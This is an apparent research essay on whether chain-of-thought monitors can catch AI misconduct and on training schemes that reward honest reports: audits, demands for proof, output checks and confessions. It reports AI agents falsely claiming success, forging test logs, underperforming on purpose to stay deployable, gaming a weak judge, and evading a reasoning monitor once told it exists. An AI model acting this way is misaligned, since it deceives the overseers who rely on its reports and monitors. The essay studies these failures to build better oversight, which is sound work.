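Until recently, the evidence on this point was fairly encouraging. OpenAI had found that models that reason longer are easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then used did not appear to degrade monitorability meaningfully. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI also presented models' difficulty in controlling their own reasoning as good news for safety, since a model that cannot control its reasoning will struggle to hide things in it.

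OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using monitors that saw different parts of each attempt. A monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. A monitor that read everything also generally did worse on Astra, but one that saw only actions and outputs did better. Astra's reasoning tended to be shorter and was more often empty or nearly empty. The gap between the models narrowed when Astra reasoned at length, but it persisted in some tests.

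Astra also had far more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.5 Thinking or Sol. OpenAI gave the models ordinary questions with an instruction about the style or content of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7%, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%.

Astra can also do more than Sol without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems each model could solve this way, and estimated a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. An agent that doesn't need to reason in writing leaves less for a monitor to read, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

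In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. When Astra didn't know it was being monitored, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught every successful attack. When Astra learned from a message that such a monitor was present, the monitor caught substantially fewer, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. A monitor that read the whole record still caught every successful attack.

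Reading the whole record helped much less in catching deliberate failure. OpenAI told the models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring read the full attempts and caught almost none from either model. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one.

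Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave or to evade a monitor, so they measure ability more than inclination. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text. When a hidden side task required written reasoning, a monitor that could see the whole record always detected it.

Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, though OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the reasoning took place. If that is right, withholding the chain of thought from graders was not enough to keep it informative. Withholding it may still have helped, because OpenAI reports no version of Astra trained with the reasoning exposed to graders, and such a version might have been even harder to monitor. Astra's control increased along with what it could do without written reasoning,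 but OpenAI was still investigating whether one explained the other.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving the monitorability of reasoning a core goal, and adds that the results show a need for ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. OpenAI still monitors the full record, including the chain of thought, whenever Astra uses tools, both in training and after release, and the internal system can alert people who can stop the work. OpenAI has also published data and code from its monitorability tests so that other developers can report comparable results.

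If later models decline in the same way, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current monitors can detect many forms of misconduct. It says it will not accept a decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model behaves well outside its training. The alternatives it is considering include monitors that read activations, and confessions, in which a model separately reports what it did wrong.

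## Rewarding honest reports when the grader sees less

Confessions are one of several ways to reward honesty without giving the grader everything the agent saw and did. A developer can also audit a random sample of attempts, demand proof for claims of success, or check the finished work independently. These methods let the grader tell a failed attempt from a successful one, at least some of the time. A confession instead lets the agent earn a separate reward by admitting a failure.

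Claims of success need the most checking. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compared the agents' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine of the reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined cases in which a coding agent, challenged by a user, conceded that its claim was wrong or unsupported. Overstated success was the most common problem, at 69.3%. Users probably challenge claims of success more often than admissions of failure, but the pattern fits the incentives, because an agent rarely gains by inventing a failure.

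### Random audits

Suppose the report-only grader reruns the tests on a random share $p$ of the coding agent's success reports. A false claim that escapes the audit earns 1, and a caught one earns $-c$. After a failed attempt, a false claim is worth on average

$$(1-p) - pc = 1 - p(1+c)$$

and an admission is worth 0.2. Honesty therefore pays when

$$p > \frac{0.8}{1+c}$$

| Reward for a caught false claim | Audit rate above which honesty pays |
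|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| −1 | 40% |
| −7 | 10% |
| −79 | 1% |

The top row matches a formula in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019), a study of how a group can decide on a project when its members may misstate what they know. In one version of its model, a caught liar loses only what the lie would have gained. The required audit rate is then one minus the ratio of the worst outcome to the claimed outcome, or $1 - 0.2/1 = 80\%$ for the coding agent.

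An audit prevents a failed attempt from looking like a success to the grader, but only in the attempts it covers. The agent doesn't know which attempts those will be, so the audit affects the expected reward of every false claim. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models a principal who sets a separate audit probability for each possible report. In the coding example, only success reports need auditing. With a penalty of 7, an honest agent that succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts would trigger about six extra test runs.

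The idea of making punishment harsher when it is less certain goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that punishment must increase "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty". Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* applies this idea to Christiano's informed oversight problem. The overseer needs a test that has some chance, however small, of detecting each forbidden action. The overseer then makes the penalty inversely proportional to that chance, so that any action the agent knows to be forbidden has a negative expected reward.

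In Saunders's example, an agent writes an essay using a library far too large for the overseer to read. The overseer picks some books at random and compares them with the essay. If the library holds 1,000 books, the agent copied from one of them, and the overseer checks ten, the chance of detection is 1%. If undetected copying earns a reward of 1, the penalty for detected copying must exceed 99 to make the expected reward from copying negative.

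Saunders suggests extending the method to random locations in the agent's memory, which would let an overseer look for deception without reading a whole computation. He also considers giving the overseer random strings of advice about how the agent might be deceiving it. Most would be nonsense, but some might lead the overseer to believe that every safe action is forbidden.

### Why large penalties may not work

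Saunders assumes that the agent correctly models the modified reward. An agent that learns by trial and error is not affected by the penalty until an audit catches it lying. Suppose it lies in 1% of its failed attempts, and the developer audits 1% of success reports and gives a penalty of 79 for each lie found. Over 1,000 failed attempts, the agent tells about ten lies, and there is a 90% chance that no audit catches any of them. Each undetected lie earns a reward of 1, so training makes lying more common until the audits begin to catch it. An agent that reasons about its grader might respond sooner if it is warned about the audits.

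The training algorithm can also shrink the penalty. In the earlier group of five attempts, GRPO gave an undetected false claim an advantage of +0.5 and the admission −2. If an audit catches the false claim and assigns a reward of −7, the advantages become −1.99 for the false claim and +0.31 for the admission. On average, training favours the admission only when the audit rate exceeds 52%, rather than 10%.

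A larger penalty barely helps, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which the penalty also increases. In this group, no penalty brings the required audit rate below 50%. Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation would restore the thresholds in the table, but rare penalties would then cause very large updates.

Audits also make mistakes. At the threshold, wrongly failing 5% of true success reports lowers the average reward for a success by 0.04, whatever the size of the penalty. Missed lies matter more. If audits caught only 13% of false successes, as Advani's strongest judge did, a penalty of 7 would require auditing 77% of success reports. No penalty can deter the kinds of lies that audits never catch.

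A severe penalty can also distort an honest agent's work. Saunders imagines an agent choosing between an essay on Shakespeare and one on an obscure blog post. It is more likely to repeat a published argument by accident if it writes about Shakespeare, so it may choose the blog post even if the Shakespeare essay would be more valuable. It may also prefer actions in which any faults would be hard to detect. Saunders proposes scaling the penalty by the actual chance of detection, but he acknowledges that this chance is hard to know.

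An audit can also come too late. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025), which studies how to allocate resources without payments, notes that punishment is limited when the audit happens after the winner has received the prize. In training, the equivalent is an audit that finishes after the false claim has changed the agent's weights. One suggestion, from a discussion of Dearnaley's *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, is to return to a saved version of the model, correct the score and train again from there, which repairs the update but discards the training done since.

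### Requiring proof of success

A grader can instead treat a success claim as false unless the agent supplies evidence for it. The coding agent would have to attach the output of a test run showing 20 passes. A failed attempt has no such output, so the grader can tell it apart from a successful one. The grader only has to read a few lines rather than the whole record.

Economists have studied a similar situation in which one person can prove favourable facts to another or stay silent. Their classic result, called unravelling, is usually traced to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. As *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) summarises the logic, someone who can prove that the facts are highly favourable will do so because the proof leads the other person to respond more generously.

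Suppose the agent has passed 17, 18, 19 or 20 tests, with equal probability, and its reward equals the grader's best estimate of the number. If the agent always stayed silent, the estimate would be 18.5, so an agent with 19 or 20 passes would do better by showing its log. Silence would then mean 17 or 18 passes, and the estimate would fall to 17.5. An agent with 18 passes would now show its log as well, so silence would mean 17. The grader can therefore learn the number in every case without forcing the agent to disclose it.

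This works only if the agent cannot forge its evidence. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) describes the classic model, in which evidence may be vague but must be consistent with the truth. An agent that passed 19 of 20 tests could show that it passed at least 15, but not that it passed all 20. But a language model can write false evidence, such as a perfect test log for a program it never ran.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes a case, Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model has already produced evidence of this kind. The model learned to simulate an agent's environment and began adding assurances of success to the tool outputs it predicted. These assurances raised a judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. A developer should therefore have the agent point to a line in a log that the testing software wrote, and have a program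 fetch that line for the grader.

Genuine evidence can also mislead if the agent chooses which of it to show. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that unravelling fails when the receiver doesn't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has no more. Suppose a test passes a broken program one time in four. If the agent runs the test five times, it has a 76% chance of getting at least one pass, and it can show the grader only a passing run. The developer can prevent this by having the testing software report every run.

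An honest agent also loses some rewards when the grader rejects unsupported claims. If the agent repairs the program but loses the log, it earns 0 for truthfully reporting success, but would earn 0.2 for falsely reporting failure. The rule can thus encourage agents to deny successes that are hard to document.

Agents may also spend effort making their good work visible, such as by rerunning tests that have already passed or choosing a repair that is easy to demonstrate over a better one. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification when the agent gives up some real performance to do it. Requiring one specified piece of evidence limits the problem, because extra evidence then earns no reward.

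*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a study of communication among AI agents, points out that demanding proof of every statement would eventually require the agent to hand over most of its record. It also proposes checking a random selection of claims and discounting those that nobody could check. If one of a report's ten claims is false and the grader checks three at random, it has a 30% chance of finding the false one. The developer can set the penalty with the same formula as for audits.

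### Independent checks of the finished work

Even a genuine log may come from a different version of the work from the one delivered. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program for starting repairs produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. An earlier version may have passed, but that would not show that the delivered file works. Running the delivered file on both cases would show whether the report was correct.

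*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends taking evidence from the system that holds the result. The developer verifies an agent's database migration by inspecting the migration file and the database's new structure, then running a test on an isolated copy. The developer verifies a change to a cloud service by reading the settings back from the service. These checks prevent a failure from looking like a success when a statement is about the finished work, but many reports also contain other statements.

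| Statement in the report | Can a check of the final state settle it? |
|---|---|
| "All 20 tests pass" | Yes, if the tests give consistent results |
| "I changed no other files" | Partly. A comparison with the original files misses changes that the agent later reversed |
| "I saw all 20 tests pass" | No. The grader needs the agent's test output |
| "I reread my changes" | No. The grader needs a record of the agent's actions |
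| "I rejected the other repair because it was slower" | No. Even the full record may not reveal the real reason |

Simple checks would catch many false reports. *ResearchEnvBench* (2026) asked agents to set up the software that research code needs, then compared their reports with hidden tests. Some agents gave the location of a Python program that did not exist, or a version number that did not match the installed version. Others reported that a graphics processor was available without running the test for it. The agents often seemed to infer from an error-free installation log that everything worked.

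A person or another agent who uses the result can serve as the check, as the customers may have done in Advani's telecom tasks. This works only if they can observe the result and have no reason to go along with a false report.

The main drawback is having to build a check for every kind of claim that affects the reward. Rerunning twenty existing tests is easy, but there may be no test for whether a redesign will make a program easier to maintain.

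### OpenAI's confessions

In the coding example, a larger reward for admitting failure would discourage lying but would also raise the reward for failing. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this conflict. After the model gives its main answer, a system message asks for a confession, which a separate reward model scores only for honesty.

In its confession, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. The confession's score affects only the training of the confession. Nothing the model admits changes the reward for its main answer, so a model that cheated can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for confessing. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an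 anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

The original argument assumed that a false report was an easier way to earn a high reward than a real success. That assumption does not hold for the second output, the confession, because the agent can confess honestly whether or not it succeeded. If an honest confession earns a reward of 1 and the judge recognises it 95% of the time, lying earns a higher expected reward only if the judge accepts more than 95% of false denials. The equivalent threshold for the coding agent's main report was 20%.

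Barak and colleagues make the same argument with a programming task on which the model has a 10% chance of succeeding honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating earns more reward on the task. But even if the model could also fool the confession judge half the time, it would do better by confessing, as long as the judge can verify an honest confession more than half the time. They expect verification to be easy because the model can point to exactly what it did wrong.

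OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The denominator includes cases in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess 22% of its misconduct.

In another experiment, OpenAI trained the main answer and the confession against the same weak judge. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted poorly, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The judge's accuracy on the main answers fell during training, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

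This is good evidence that confessions can help a judge that has the relevant facts but assesses them badly. It is weaker evidence that they help when the judge lacks information, because the judge could see the whole letter and could count the words once the model pointed out a sentence of the wrong length.

### What the confession judge cannot see

The confession judge does not receive the model's chain of thought. Barak and colleagues said that including it had not seemed to help much, and that they wanted a method that would still work if future models' reasoning became unreadable. Without the chain of thought, the judge may have no evidence of misconduct beyond what the answer reveals.

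The report-only grader is the extreme case. If it accepts every denial and recognises 95% of honest confessions, a false denial earns 1 and an honest confession earns 0.95 on average. Even if it accepts every confession, honesty earns only as much as lying. With separate rewards, honesty can still earn more than lying under a less accurate judge, but the judge needs some chance of catching a false denial.

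A commenter on the proposal described a model that tampers with a measurement so subtly that the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the model explains the tampering, the judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding and marking the confession down. The model therefore scores better by mentioning a few minor faults and leaving out the serious one. Another commenter said the method still faces the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since a model could learn to confess whatever a human observer would have noticed.

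The first commenter suggested a bonus based on the seriousness of the worst fault the model accurately confesses. In the example, just over 5% of the ordinary reward would be enough. If the judge understood the explanation only 20% of the time, the bonus would have to be about four times the ordinary reward. It would also have to be kept separate from the main answer, or the agent could gain reward by doing something serious in order to confess it. One researcher replied that they were exploring judges with more computing power than the model and heavy penalties for failing to report tampering.

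In the January 2026 follow-up, models trained with a newer version of the method became more likely to admit misconduct overall, but less likely to admit it in a test of deliberate underperformance. Barak and colleagues found that most of the apparent failures were borderline. The model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to keep its score below 50%, above which it would not be deployed. A judge can check the wrong answers against a key, but it has much less evidence of the motive.

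Confessions also cover only what the developer thought to ask about. In OpenAI's monitorability tests, monitors often did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though they did better in some cases. In many of those tests, the monitor had to judge whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, which is not quite what confessions report.

### Other ways to train and verify admissions

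One response to the judge's blind spots is to train models on admissions that are easy to check and hope that honesty generalises. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) trained models to admit factual errors they had been made to produce. The trained models were also more likely to reveal hidden objectives in sabotage tasks. Questioning the trained models exposed hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no missed cases or false alarms. The original model lied under the same questioning and scored 0. The trained models' admissions could still be far from complete, revealing between 28% and 100% of the details of their objectives.

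Models also confess to things they have not done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed to four traits in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no hidden trait made a specific and alarming confession whose details came largely from the wording of the question.

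Even a low rate of false confessions matters when misconduct is rare. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of attempts and always admits it, but also confesses falsely in 2.5% of the others. About 71% of its confessions will then be false. A judge that rewards confessions without checking them could increase that share.

Dearnaley's untested proposal would make some admissions easier to verify. An agent that finds a flaw in a training task's grader could report it and earn a reward of 1.1 instead of 1. As proof, it would submit two nearly identical answers that both plainly fail the task, one of which exploits the flaw so that the grader passes it. Reporting would earn more reward on average than exploiting the flaw if the developer accepted more than 91% of valid reports. The developer could catch false reports with tasks known to be secure, and test the agent's honesty with tasks that contain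 a known flaw.

A reply to *RLVR that rewards red teaming the training environment*, a similar proposal, suggests giving the agent's instructions to a weaker model and checking whether the weaker model's scores rise sharply. As with confessions, the developer would reward only what the agent wrote after finishing the task. The reply warns against penalising the earlier work, because the agent might then learn to exploit flaws in ways it would not later report. These proposals could find faults in the grader but would not help with an ordinary false claim, such as the agent saying it had reread a file when it had not. They also reward the agent for getting better at finding exploits.

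### Admissions can disappear before training rewards them

Audits, demands for proof and separate rewards can reinforce an agent's admissions of failure only if it still makes some. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied models that had first learned to admit failure and then went through a second stage of training that rewarded only correct answers. The models' main task was to combine four numbers to reach a target. Across 20 runs of the same procedure, a small model solved 34% to 49% of the problems and admitted 26% to 90% of its failures.

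Very small differences could produce this variation. In the test with the widest range of results out of eight, Feng and colleagues restarted training ten times from the same saved state, changing only the random sampling of later answers. The final models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. In experiments on programming tasks, rewarding admissions directly could increase them or bring them back while the model still occasionally made them. Once admissions had disappeared from the model's sampled answers, there was nothing for the reward to reinforce.

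Feng and colleagues also tested the idea that an outcome-based score discourages honest admissions because it penalises all the text of a failed attempt. The score discouraged admissions in all 517 groups where they could measure the effect. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the report from the score raised the admission rate by an average of 19 percentage points. That supports rewarding the report separately, but larger follow-ups did not show that shielding reliably made the results more consistent.

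A penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour worked better when the researchers applied it only to failed answers in the correct format. In a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the share of failures that the model falsely claimed as successes from 27% to 14%, and the share it left unmentioned from 21% to 2%. The larger model also solved slightly more problems, whereas the smaller one solved fewer. The rate of admitting failure did not vary as much in some other model families, so a developer would need to measure it throughout training and across more than one run.
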